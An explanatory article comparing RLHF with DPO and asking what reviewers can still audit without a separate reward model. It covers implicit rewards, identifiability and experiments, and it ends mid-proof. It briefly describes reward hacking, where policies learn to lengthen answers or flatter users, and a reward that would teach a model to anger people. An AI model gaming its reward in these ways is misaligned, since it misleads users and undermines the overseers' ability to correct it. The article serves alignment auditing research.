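# What oversight loses when language models are trained without a separate reward model

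## How preference training works with and without a separate reward model

Preference training is a late stage in making a chatbot. A developer takes a language model that already writes fluent text, collects judgements about which of two answers to the same prompt is better, and adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. The classic method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses the judgements to train a separate network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov et al., 2023) showed that a developer can leave this network out and train the language model on the judgements directly. This method, known as DPO, is simpler and needs less computation, and many builders of open models adopted it.

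DPO's lack of a separate reward model may matter to auditors, the people inside or outside a company who check what a model has learned to do. With a reward model, they can enter an answer and get a number for how strongly training would favour it. How much of this ability they lose with DPO depends on how the two methods work.

### Probabilities and preference pairs

A language model works on tokens, chunks of text about the size of a short word. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. The probability that the model produces a particular answer is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. For example, the model will produce a three-token answer with token probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 2% of the time. Real answers often have hundreds of tokens, which makes their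 probabilities tiny, so programs add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead of multiplying the probabilities themselves.

In reinforcement learning, the study of learning by trial and error, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action. In preference training, the policy is the language model being trained, and an action is a whole answer. The reference model is the same language model as it was before preference training.

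A preference pair consists of two answers to one prompt and a label for the better one. In *Lecture 1* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert gives the example of a request to explain in one sentence why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and the atmosphere "and stuff" and concludes that it's basically just physics. The label shows only that the Rayleigh answer is better, not why or by how much.

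Developers collect preference pairs because they can't write a formula for good answers. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls it "effectively impossible" to capture complex human values in a single reward function. Most people can tell which of two poems is better, even if they can't write a good poem or define what makes one good.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to rank answers for InstructGPT, whose training recipe became the standard account of RLHF. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time, so even careful human labels are noisy. Today another AI model often judges the answers instead. Some recent datasets use no judge at all. According to Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, the makers of the open models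 Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took their winning answers from a large model and their losing answers from a small one of the same family.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from pairs to scores, both methods need an assumption about how scores produce preferences. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the probability that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Neural networks naturally output numbers that can also be negative, so practitioners write each strength as the exponential of a reward $r$. For a prompt $x$ the formula then becomes

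$$P(A \text{ beats } B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. If the rewards are equal, A wins 50% of the time. If A's reward is higher by 1, A wins 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 3, A wins 95% of the time.

The predicted preference between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. Adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes no prediction, so a reward of 2.3 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted their scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged zero.

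The Bradley-Terry model also assumes that one number per answer can capture people's preferences. If most people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three rewards can reproduce those preferences. Lambert calls the model "a useful approximation, not a law of nature" in *Lecture 2*, and this applies equally to RLHF and DPO, since both use it.

### RLHF: fit a reward model, then train the policy on it

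To build InstructGPT, OpenAI first trained a GPT-3 model to imitate good answers to about 13,000 prompts. This supervised model later served as the reference model.

Next came the explicit reward model. The team took a supervised model, removed the final layer, which turns internal activity into token probabilities, and trained the network to output a single number instead. The training data were rankings on about 33,000 prompts. A contractor ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and each ranking broke down into between 6 and 36 pairs. For a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, training reduces the loss

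$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which is small when the reward model gives the winner a clear lead. If the winner leads by 1, the loss is about 0.31; if it trails by 1, about 1.31. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even though the largest policy had 175 billion, because Ouyang and colleagues found that training a reward model of the larger size could be unstable. So the scorer was a much smaller network than the biggest model it helped to train.

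The policy learned from the scores only after that. It wrote answers to prompts from another set of about 31,000, which had no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

Left alone, this process goes wrong. The reward model has learned from a limited set of pairs and has flaws, and a policy under pressure to raise its score will tend to exploit them. This is reward hacking. Lambert's examples include answers that grow longer because length happens to score well, and answers that flatter the user. The standard defence is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, so that the full objective is

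$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, and $\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}$ means the average over answers that the policy writes. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference model's. It is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers, and it is zero when the policy has not moved from the reference model. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Lambert's *Training Overview* explains that a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy near its starting point, while a smaller one gives it more freedom to change in ways that increase reward.

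When training ends, the developer has two trained networks. Users talk to the policy. The reward model is no longer needed for training, but the developer can still run it.

### DPO: solve for the reward and cancel it

DPO starts from the same objective and can use the same pairs. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective has an exact solution and that rearranging it gives the reward in terms of the policy.

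Take a single prompt $x$. Both terms of the objective are averages over the policy's answers, so they combine into one. Dividing by $-\beta$ then turns the maximum into a minimum:

$$\min_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\,r(x,y)\right]$$

Now build a candidate policy. Multiply the reference model's probability for each answer by $\exp(r/\beta)$, so that answers with a high reward gain. The results no longer add up to one, so divide them all by their total, $Z(x)$:

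$$Z(x) = \sum_{y}\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

With this definition, the bracket in the minimum equals $\log(\pi/\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The average of the first term is the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, which is never negative and is zero only when the two are identical. The second term does not depend on $\pi$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$.

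In the formula, a smaller $\beta$ makes differences in reward change the answers' probabilities more. If one answer's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7 when $\beta$ is 0.1, but only about 1.1 when $\beta$ is 1.

As a recipe for building a policy the formula is of little use, since $Z(x)$ is a sum over every text the model could possibly write. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

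$$r(x,y) = \beta\log Z(x) + \beta\log\big(\pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

The awkward sum is still there, as an extra term that depends on the prompt and not on the answer. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same $\beta\log Z(x)$, so the subtraction removes it:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B\mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(B\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B\mid x)}\right)$$

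What remains is a set of probabilities that a computer can get from two language models. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in the place of $\pi^*$. The log-ratio for each answer is then its implicit reward:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$$

Training adjusts the policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible. For each pair the loss is

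$$-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the reward model's loss again, with the implicit reward where the score used to be.

An explicit reward is the output of a separate network, while an implicit reward compares the language model before and after training to measure how much more probable training has made an answer. This is why the DPO paper is subtitled *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*, though the algebra holds exactly only for the optimal policy, which real training may not reach.

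### A worked example

Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and the label in a pair favours A over B. Training doubles the probability of A and halves that of B.

| Answer | Reference model | Trained policy | Ratio | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (winner) | 0.02 | 0.04 | 2 | 0.1 × log 2 ≈ +0.069 |
| B (loser) | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0.1 × log 0.5 ≈ −0.069 |

The implicit rewards differ by about 0.139, and the sigmoid of 0.139 is about 0.53. So the two models together predict that A beats B about 53% of the time.

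With $\beta$ at 0.1, a predicted preference of 90% for A would require A's probability relative to B's to grow by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Over long answers, this takes only a small change per token. If both answers have 200 tokens, each token's probability needs to move by only 5 or 6%, up in A and down in B.

The implicit reward also differs from the probability of an answer. If A's probability had risen only to 0.03 and B's had fallen only to 0.04, the policy would still produce B more often than A, but A would have the higher implicit reward (+0.041 against −0.022).

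The loss also doesn't require A's probability to rise. If A's probability fell to 0.01 and B's to 0.00625, the gap between the implicit rewards would be the same 0.139 and the loss would not change. Lambert reports that in practice DPO lowers the probability of both winners and losers, but lowers it less for winners. The lost probability must shift to other answers, possibly ones that appear in no preference pair, and Lambert says the practical effect is not well understood.

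Anyone with both models can easily compute an implicit reward. Lambert's sample code for DPO computes it for the winning and losing answers in every training batch. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) had DPO-trained language models write several answers to each prompt, then ranked the answers by implicit reward. They used the highest- and lowest-ranked answers as a new preference pair for another round of DPO. Two models gained 8 and 9 percentage points, after correction for length, on AlpacaEval 2, a leaderboard that measures how often a judge prefers a model's answers.

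The raw implicit reward was not good enough for this. The answers it ranked highest were on average 1,031 characters longer than those it ranked lowest, so Chen and colleagues had to subtract a penalty for length. They also mixed in some of the original preference data because they did not trust the implicit reward as a stand-in for human judgement. The gains therefore came from the corrected method. Still, they could measure the length bias in the implicit reward without a separate reward model.

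### What a reviewer can do with an explicit reward model

A reviewer who has the reward model can score any text, including text that the policy didn't write and is unlikely to write. For example, the reviewer can write a polite refusal, a flattering falsehood and a set of instructions for a burglary, and compare their scores. OpenAI's team routinely used its reward model on other models' text, and chose between versions of rival models by their scores. Two of the researchers also spent an hour each looking for an opening text that would make plain GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team chose the one that gave GPT-3 the highest reward.

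In RLHF, the reviewer can also do this before the policy is trained, because the reward model is complete before reinforcement learning starts. A reviewer who finds that it favours length or flattery can have it fixed before any policy learns from it. If developers repeat the cycle, training a new reward model on pairs from the latest policy, the reviewer can check again in each round. DPO doesn't allow a check before training, because the implicit reward develops only as the policy is trained. When training begins, the policy and the reference model are identical, so every ratio is 1 and every implicit reward is zero.

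Finally, the reviewer can examine the scorer apart from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether their reward models had merely learned the tastes of particular contractors. They split the contractors into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the remaining group. The reward models predicted the choices of the unfamiliar contractors 69.6% of the time, against 72.4% for the contractors who had supplied the training data. This shows that the scores carry over to other people from the same pool of workers, though not that those people's judgements were sound. The test required no policy. If a finished chatbot misbehaves, a test of this kind can help to distinguish a fault in the scorer from a fault in what the policy learned from the scores.

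With DPO, a reviewer has the preference pairs, the reference model, the trained policy and a formula that computes scores from the two models. Can a reviewer learn as much about what training favoured from these as from a separate reward model, or is alignment harder to audit without one?

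## What the mathematics says can be recovered from a directly trained model

In the ideal case a reviewer can recover almost everything. *Direct Preference Optimization* contains a proof that the implicit reward can match any reward function, apart from a term that depends only on the prompt. If a reward $r$ explains people's preferences, then some policy has the implicit reward

$$\hat r(x,y) = r(x,y) - f(x)$$

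where $f(x)$ is $\beta\log Z(x)$, the term that cancels out of the DPO loss. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that, among all the rewards that differ only by such a term, exactly one has the form of an implicit reward.

The proof rests on these assumptions:

- People's preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, or the Plackett-Luce model, which extends it to rankings of several answers.
- The reference model gives every possible answer a probability above zero, and $\beta$ is above zero.
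- Training can set the probability of each answer to each prompt independently of all the others.

To apply the result to a finished model, a reviewer must also assume that training reached the optimum and that the preference pairs cover the answers in question.

### What pairs leave open under both methods

A small example shows why the prompt-only term disappears. Suppose that $\beta$ is 1 and that a prompt has only three possible answers.

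| Answer | Reference model | Reward | Reward plus 10 | Optimal policy | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 2 | 12 | 0.80 | +0.47 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 11 | 0.15 | −0.53 |
| C | 0.25 | 0 | 10 | 0.05 | −1.53 |

The optimal policy for the original rewards is found by multiplying the reference probabilities by $e^2$, $e^1$ and $e^0$, which gives 3.69, 0.68 and 0.25, and then dividing each product by their total, 4.62. Adding 10 to every reward multiplies the products and their total by the same factor, about 22,000, so the policy stays the same. The preferences don't change either, because the gaps between the rewards are the same.

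The implicit reward preserves the differences in reward between answers to the same prompt, and it is zero for an answer whose probability training left unchanged. Because the probabilities add up to one, training can't lower all of them. Every prompt therefore has at least one answer with an implicit reward of zero or more, even if all its answers are terrible, so a reviewer can't use implicit rewards to find the prompts for which the model has no good answer.

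A separate reward model doesn't solve this problem, because it learns from the same pairs. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that the reward model's training loss stays the same if a prompt-dependent constant is added to its scores. Each model may therefore have a different constant, which is a problem when developers combine several models by taking the median or lowest score. The paper adds a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. This makes the models' scores comparable by setting a convention, but it adds no information about whether both answers in a pair were good or both were bad.

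Different data could supply some of that information. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't require both answers in a comparison to belong to the same prompt. If people also compared answers to different prompts, a reward model could learn how the prompts' constants differ. Standard DPO couldn't use these judgements, because the two $\beta\log Z(x)$ terms would belong to different prompts and wouldn't cancel. An explicit reward model therefore has an advantage here, but only if the developer collects such comparisons.

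With either method, there may also be no reward that fits the preferences exactly. This happens when preferences are circular, but Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* that it can also happen when preferences have a consistent order. Suppose A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time. Each gap in reward must then be 1, so A must lead C by 2 and beat it 88% of the time. If people choose A over C only 73% of the time, no three scores fit. Wills and colleagues measure the size of such mismatches over all triples of answers and prove that a larger network can't remove the resulting error. In these cases, the reward a reviewer reads under either method only approximates people's preferences.

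### What training aimed at and what it produced

The formula for the implicit reward needs only a fine-tuned model and its base model, so it also applies to models trained without DPO. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) applied it to models including Llama-2-chat, which Meta trained with imitation and RLHF, and Vicuna, whose developers trained it only to imitate conversations with ChatGPT. For each, the log-ratio between the fine-tuned model and its base model is a reward for which the fine-tuned model is the optimal policy.

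These log-ratios contain usable information. Mitchell and colleagues took the log-ratio from a pair of small models and added it to the log-probabilities of a large base model, without fine-tuning the large model. Averaged over three model families and two datasets, the combination closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between the small fine-tuned model and the large fine-tuned one.

Because the formula always yields some reward, finding one isn't evidence that anyone trained for it. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) defines an implicit reward between Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama, although neither company fine-tuned its model from the other's. An implicit reward describes a difference between two models, and it describes what training produced when one model is the other's starting point.

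An explicit reward model describes what training aimed at. With RLHF a reviewer has both and can compare them. If reinforcement learning had reached the exact optimum, the two would agree on the gap between any two answers to a prompt:

$$\hat r(x,A) - \hat r(x,B) = r(x,A) - r(x,B)$$

Suppose the reward model scores an honest answer 2 and a flattering one 1, but the trained policy's implicit reward is 0.5 higher for the flattering answer. The policy moved towards flattery even though the reward model scored the honest answer higher, so the reviewer should look for the fault in the reinforcement learning stage. If both rewards are higher for the flattering answer, the reviewer should look at the reward model and the labels used to train it. Real training stops short of the optimum, so the sizes of the gaps will rarely match, and a difference in sign is more informative than a difference in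 size.

After DPO, the reviewer has the implicit reward but no separate target to compare it with, so the comparison has to be with the data. The natural measure is what Wills and colleagues call contextual preference accuracy, which is how often the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other answer is higher in the trained model than in the reference model. The reviewer can compute this only where labels exist. A reward model trained afterwards on the same pairs would give a second estimate of people's preferences, but DPO never used that estimate.

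### Answers that no pair covers

With unlimited preference pairs covering every answer, minimizing the DPO loss leads to the same policy as RLHF. Real datasets cover very few of the possible answers, so many different policies minimize the loss. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* that every policy RLHF can reach from a set of pairs also minimizes the DPO loss on those pairs, but that the loss also has minimizers RLHF cannot reach.

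Their counterexample has three answers. The reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and never produces C. The data consist of one pair, in which A is preferred to B. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when B's probability is zero, even if most of the probability goes to C. A policy that produces A 10% of the time and C 90% of the time therefore has the same loss as one that always produces A. RLHF would never lead to the first policy, because the KL penalty for producing C is infinite.

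The extreme case is artificial because real language models give almost any text some tiny probability, but Xu and colleagues also found a milder version. In an experiment with eight prompts and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer from 0.11 to 0.23 even though no preference pair contained it. A reviewer would see a positive implicit reward for this answer and could mistake it for a learned preference. The explicit reward model in the same experiment also gave high scores to some answers outside the data, but the KL penalty on answers the policy wrote during training kept the policy from following those scores.

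The mathematics doesn't show that either the explicit reward model's score or the score recovered from the directly trained model is reliable for answers that the preference pairs don't cover. Only experiments can show which score predicts preferences better on new data. The explicit reward model still has one advantage, because even an unfounded high score from it shows which way training was pushing the policy.

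### When the policy cannot express the true reward

DPO has no second stage that could go wrong, and its result matches people's preferences as closely as possible, but only by a measure that depends on how often each comparison appears in the data. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025) work out the consequences in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, an oral presentation at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

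The equivalence proof assumes that training can adjust the probability of each answer independently. Gopalan explained in a talk, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator* (2025), that a real language model has a few billion weights, while a reward function must score every possible answer to every possible prompt. Changing a weight changes many probabilities together, so the policy can express only a small subset of all reward functions. If the true reward is outside this subset, DPO is misspecified, meaning that it is estimating a reward its model can't represent.

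Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then picks the expressible reward that minimizes

$$\sum_{x,A,B} n_{x,A,B}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p^*(A \text{ beats } B \mid x)\,\|\,\hat p(A \text{ beats } B \mid x)\big)$$

Here $p^*$ is the true preference probability, $\hat p$ is the probability the implicit reward predicts, $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are, and $n_{x,A,B}$ is the number of pairs in the data comparing A with B. When the true reward is expressible, every term can reach zero, so the counts don't matter. Otherwise, DPO trades accuracy on rare comparisons for accuracy on common ones.

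Their example has one prompt and three answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number $\theta$, and its probabilities are proportional to $e^{\theta}$ for A, $e^{-\theta}$ for B and 1 for C. The policy starts at $\theta = 0$, where all three answers are equally likely.

Measured relative to C, the implicit rewards are $\beta\theta$ for A, $-\beta\theta$ for B and 0 for C. If either A or B is above C, the other is below it, so no value of $\theta$ gives the true order, in which both are above C. The pair counts determine which mistake DPO makes. The table shows the outcomes for $\beta = 1$.

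| Pairs in the data | Implicit reward of A, B, C | Resulting order | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0, 0, 0 | none | 1.00 |
| Nearly all A against C | +1, −1, 0 | A, C, B | 0.85 |
| Equal numbers of each | −0.43, +0.43, 0 | B, C, A | 1.17 |
| Nearly all A against B | −0.5, +0.5, 0 | B, C, A | 1.20 |

When nearly all pairs compare A with C, training fits the true gap of 1 between them by raising $\theta$, which also pushes down B, the best answer. B ends up last, its probability falls from 33% to 9%, and the policy is worse on average than before training. In this example, DPO starts to move in the wrong direction once there are about 3.65 times as many pairs of A and C as of each other kind. Better labelling or longer training would not help, because the labels already follow the true reward, the data are unlimited and the loss reaches its exact minimum.

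RLHF would avoid this failure if its reward model were accurate. The reward model doesn't depend on $\theta$ and can learn the values 1, 2 and 0 from any mix of pairs that includes enough of each kind. Reinforcement learning would then lower $\theta$, since shifting probability from A to B raises the average reward.

In this example, an explicit reward model would rank B first, so a reviewer could see that the policy's preference for A was an error. After DPO, the implicit reward is derived from the policy and, like the policy, ranks A first. Only the few pairs that compare B with A or C could reveal the problem, and a reviewer who looked at the overall fit to the data might well miss it.

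It's hard to say how often this happens in practice, because a model with billions of weights is far more flexible than a model with one. Much of the paper's analysis also assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy close to the reference model, whereas *Direct Preference Optimization* used a default of 0.1. But the result about pair counts doesn't depend on a large $\beta$, and no developer can check whether the true reward is expressible.

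#### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a fix called AuxDPO. It gives each answer in the training data an extra adjustable number, $\delta$, and adds $\delta$ to the implicit reward in the loss, so the policy no longer has to fit every preference by itself.

Without limits, the extra numbers could account for all the preferences, and the policy would learn nothing. AuxDPO therefore allows only patterns of $\delta$ that would not change the policy RLHF would choose, at least for small steps away from the reference model. In the example, this means that A and B must have the same $\delta$. If $\delta$ is 1.5 for both and 0 for C, the policy contributes −0.5 for A and +0.5 for B, and the sums are the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. This solution fits every comparison exactly, so the pair counts no longer matter. Enforcing the restriction exactly would take too much computation for large models,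 so AuxDPO instead uses a penalty on each batch of data.

The team trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions from many subjects. The original model scored 25.4%, the DPO version 27.1% and the AuxDPO version 39.3%. DPO lowered the model's accuracy in law and history. AuxDPO also did much better than DPO when the team trained only a small part of the network, where the theory predicts the most trouble. This supports the explanation, although the extra numbers may also help in other ways, such as by absorbing noisy labels.

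AuxDPO does little to help a reviewer who wants a scorer. In the example, the finished policy has implicit rewards of −0.5, +0.5 and 0, so it still ranks C above A. The rest of the true reward is in the $\delta$ values, which exist only for answers in the training data, so they can't be used to score new text.

An explicit reward model can be misspecified as well. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the policies that the two methods would reach with unlimited data:

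| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can express the optimum** | RLHF and DPO tie | DPO is at least as good |
| **Policy cannot express the optimum** | RLHF is at least as good | Depends on the case |

A reward model can be weaker than the policy it is used to train. InstructGPT's reward model, for example, was far smaller than its largest policy. A weak reward model is a poor guide to what people prefer, but a reviewer can still use it to see exactly what the policy was trained to maximize, including any flaws in that objective. DPO gives the reviewer no equivalent.

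### Which audit questions survive

Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of inferring a reward function from behaviour. Its central difficulty is non-identifiability, which means that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour equally well. If an agent always takes the best action, a reward of zero for everything explains whatever it does, because all actions are then equally good. A policy trained with a KL penalty gives more information about the reward, because its probabilities reflect how much better one answer is than another.

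Even so, the policy does not fully determine the rewards. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) studied policies trained with a bonus for randomness, which works like a KL penalty once the reference model is known. They proved that perfect knowledge of such a policy leaves one number undetermined for each state, or situation in which the agent has to act. With 100 states and five actions in each, there are 500 rewards to find, but the policy supplies only 400 independent probabilities because the five in each state must add up to one.

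If a whole answer counts as one action, the state is the prompt, and the free number is the prompt-only term. If each token counts as an action, the state is all the text so far, and every partial answer has a free number of its own. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general form of this freedom, known as potential shaping. For text it amounts to

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \psi(s_t) - \psi(s_{t+1})$$

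where $s_t$ is the text before token $a_t$, and $\psi$ is any function of the text that is zero once the answer is complete. Over a whole answer, each $\psi$ after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so only the value for the prompt remains. Complete answers to one prompt keep their order and their gaps, but the credit can move freely between tokens. A reviewer therefore can't read off which word earned the reward. Deleting a phrase and comparing the two complete answers still works.

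Whether such freedom matters depends on the question. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, give a test: the data are good enough for a purpose if all the reward functions that fit them lead to the same result. Applied to a policy and its reference model, the test separates the audit questions:

- Which of two answers to one prompt did training favour? All the fitting rewards agree.
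- By how much? They agree if the reviewer knows $\beta$. Otherwise only the order is certain.
- Is an answer good in itself, or better than an answer to a different prompt? They disagree.
- What would this reward produce in a different setting? They can disagree completely.

Cao and colleagues show that watching an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments can reveal the reward up to a constant. However, a reviewer with one finished language model usually has behaviour from only one training setup. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) lists two alternatives, restricting the form of the reward or fixing the free term by convention. Bayesian methods instead return a range of plausible rewards.

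Developers may reuse a reward in a new setting, where it can have different effects. Suppose two reward functions are identical except that one adds 10 points to every answer to an angry message. In training on single answers, they produce the same policy, and comparing answers to the same prompt cannot distinguish them. In training on whole conversations, where an answer affects what the user writes next, the function with the added points rewards the policy for making people angry. An explicit reward model trained on ordinary preference pairs carries the same risk, but developers can use it to score answers to angry and friendly messages before reusing it.

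## Experiments comparing implicit and explicit rewards on unseen data

Researchers usually judge a reward by its accuracy, the share of labelled preference pairs in which it gives the preferred answer the higher score. A tie counts as half, so guessing scores 50%. The pairs have to be new, because both implicit and explicit rewards can learn their training pairs almost perfectly.

To compare the two kinds of reward fairly, researchers train two copies of the same language model on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss. One copy gets a new final layer and becomes an explicit reward model. The other is trained with DPO and scores responses with its implicit reward. Any difference in accuracy on new pairs then comes from how each copy computes its reward.

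### Familiar and unfamiliar data

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*. They started from three language models, Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B (the numbers give their sizes in billions of parameters). They trained each reward on one of three datasets: votes by visitors to the website Chatbot Arena, human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness (HH), or UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 chose the preferred responses. They then tested it on held-out pairs of responses from the same dataset and on pairs from five others, including summaries of Reddit posts and answers researched on the web.

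On familiar data, neither kind of reward had a clear advantage, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of the experiments. On unfamiliar data, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90%. The implicit reward was about 3 percentage points less accurate on average, and 7 points less at worst. The table shows the accuracies after training on HH.

| Language model | Familiar data: implicit | Familiar data: explicit | Other datasets: implicit | Other datasets: explicit |
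|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 70.8% | 70.8% | 59.7% | 64.1% |
| Gemma-7B | 75.3% | 71.7% | 66.3% | 68.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 70.7% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 68.1% |

With Gemma-7B, the implicit reward was almost 4 points better than the explicit reward on familiar pairs and 2 points worse on unfamiliar ones. A reviewer who tested only on held-out pairs from the training data would overrate the implicit reward.

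The explicit model was usually, but not always, more accurate. For Gemma-2B trained on Chatbot Arena votes, the implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate on two other datasets, UltraFeedback and a chat collection called Nectar.

Moving to another dataset changes both the prompts and the answers, so Lin and colleagues also tested each change separately. They changed the prompts by training on summaries of Reddit posts and testing on summaries of news articles. They changed only the answers by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts and having two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward in both tests. The second test is closer to an audit, in which a reviewer may want to score text from another model.

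The difference also affected models trained on the scores. Lin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B by iterative DPO, the method Chen and colleagues used, in which a reward picks new preference pairs from the model's own answers. They measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4's, after correcting for length. Ordinary DPO raised this win rate from 5.88% to 10.09%. Two further rounds raised it to 13.86% when an explicit reward model picked the pairs, but only to 11.13% when the implicit reward did. Chen and colleagues reported larger gains, but with other language models and a corrected implicit reward.

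### Why an implicit reward depends more on wording

The implicit and explicit reward models have nearly the same network, data and loss, so it's surprising that one is more accurate on new text. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) explain the gap in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* by working out how one training step changes the score of an answer outside the training data.

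When a language model reads a text, it turns everything so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden representation. Texts with similar meanings tend to have similar representations. An explicit reward model takes the representation $h$ of the prompt and the complete answer, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results:

$$r(x,y) = u \cdot h(x,y)$$

To keep the mathematics simple, Razin and colleagues assume that training changes the weights $u$ but not the representations. After one step on a pair with winner $y_w$ and loser $y_l$, the reward of a new answer $\bar y$ to a prompt $\bar x$ changes by

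$$\Delta r(\bar x,\bar y) = \eta\, g\; h(\bar x,\bar y)\cdot\big(h(x,y_w) - h(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the training step, and $g$ is a positive number that is larger when the model still ranks the pair wrongly. The new answer's reward rises if its representation is more like the winner's than the loser's. The answer's words affect its reward only through this representation, so if the network represents "yes" and "certainly" similarly, what it learns about one also applies to the other.

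An implicit reward comes from token probabilities. The last layer of a language model has a separate list of weights for every token in its vocabulary, and preference training changes these lists. The formula for the change in an implicit reward therefore compares the new answer with the preferred training answer token by token. When the preceding text is similar, matching tokens raise the new answer's reward, while different but interchangeable tokens tend to lower it.

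Suppose, for example, that a model answers a question with "yes", "sure", "no" or "nope", and is trained on a single pair in which "yes" is preferred to "no". A small step raises the weights for "yes" and lowers those for "no" by the same amount. The table gives the resulting changes in implicit reward, in multiples of the step.

| Answer | Probability before the step | Change in implicit reward |
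|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.50 | +0.6 |
| sure | 0.30 | −0.4 |
| no | 0.10 | −1.4 |
| nope | 0.05 | −0.4 |

Probabilities have to add up to one, and "yes" gains more probability than "no" loses, so all the other words must lose some. "Sure" loses exactly as much reward as "nope", even though it means the same as "yes", so the step has not improved how the implicit reward ranks those two words.

Theorem 2 in the paper turns this into a general result under four assumptions:

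- Training doesn't change the hidden representations.
- Every answer in the training pairs is a single token.
- Each kind of reward is able to rank all the training pairs correctly.
- The training steps are small enough for the process to settle.

Under these assumptions, both rewards end up ranking every training pair correctly. On test pairs made of single tokens that never appeared as training answers, however, the implicit reward has an accuracy of exactly 50%, no matter how good the hidden representations are. The proof is short. For two such tokens A and B,

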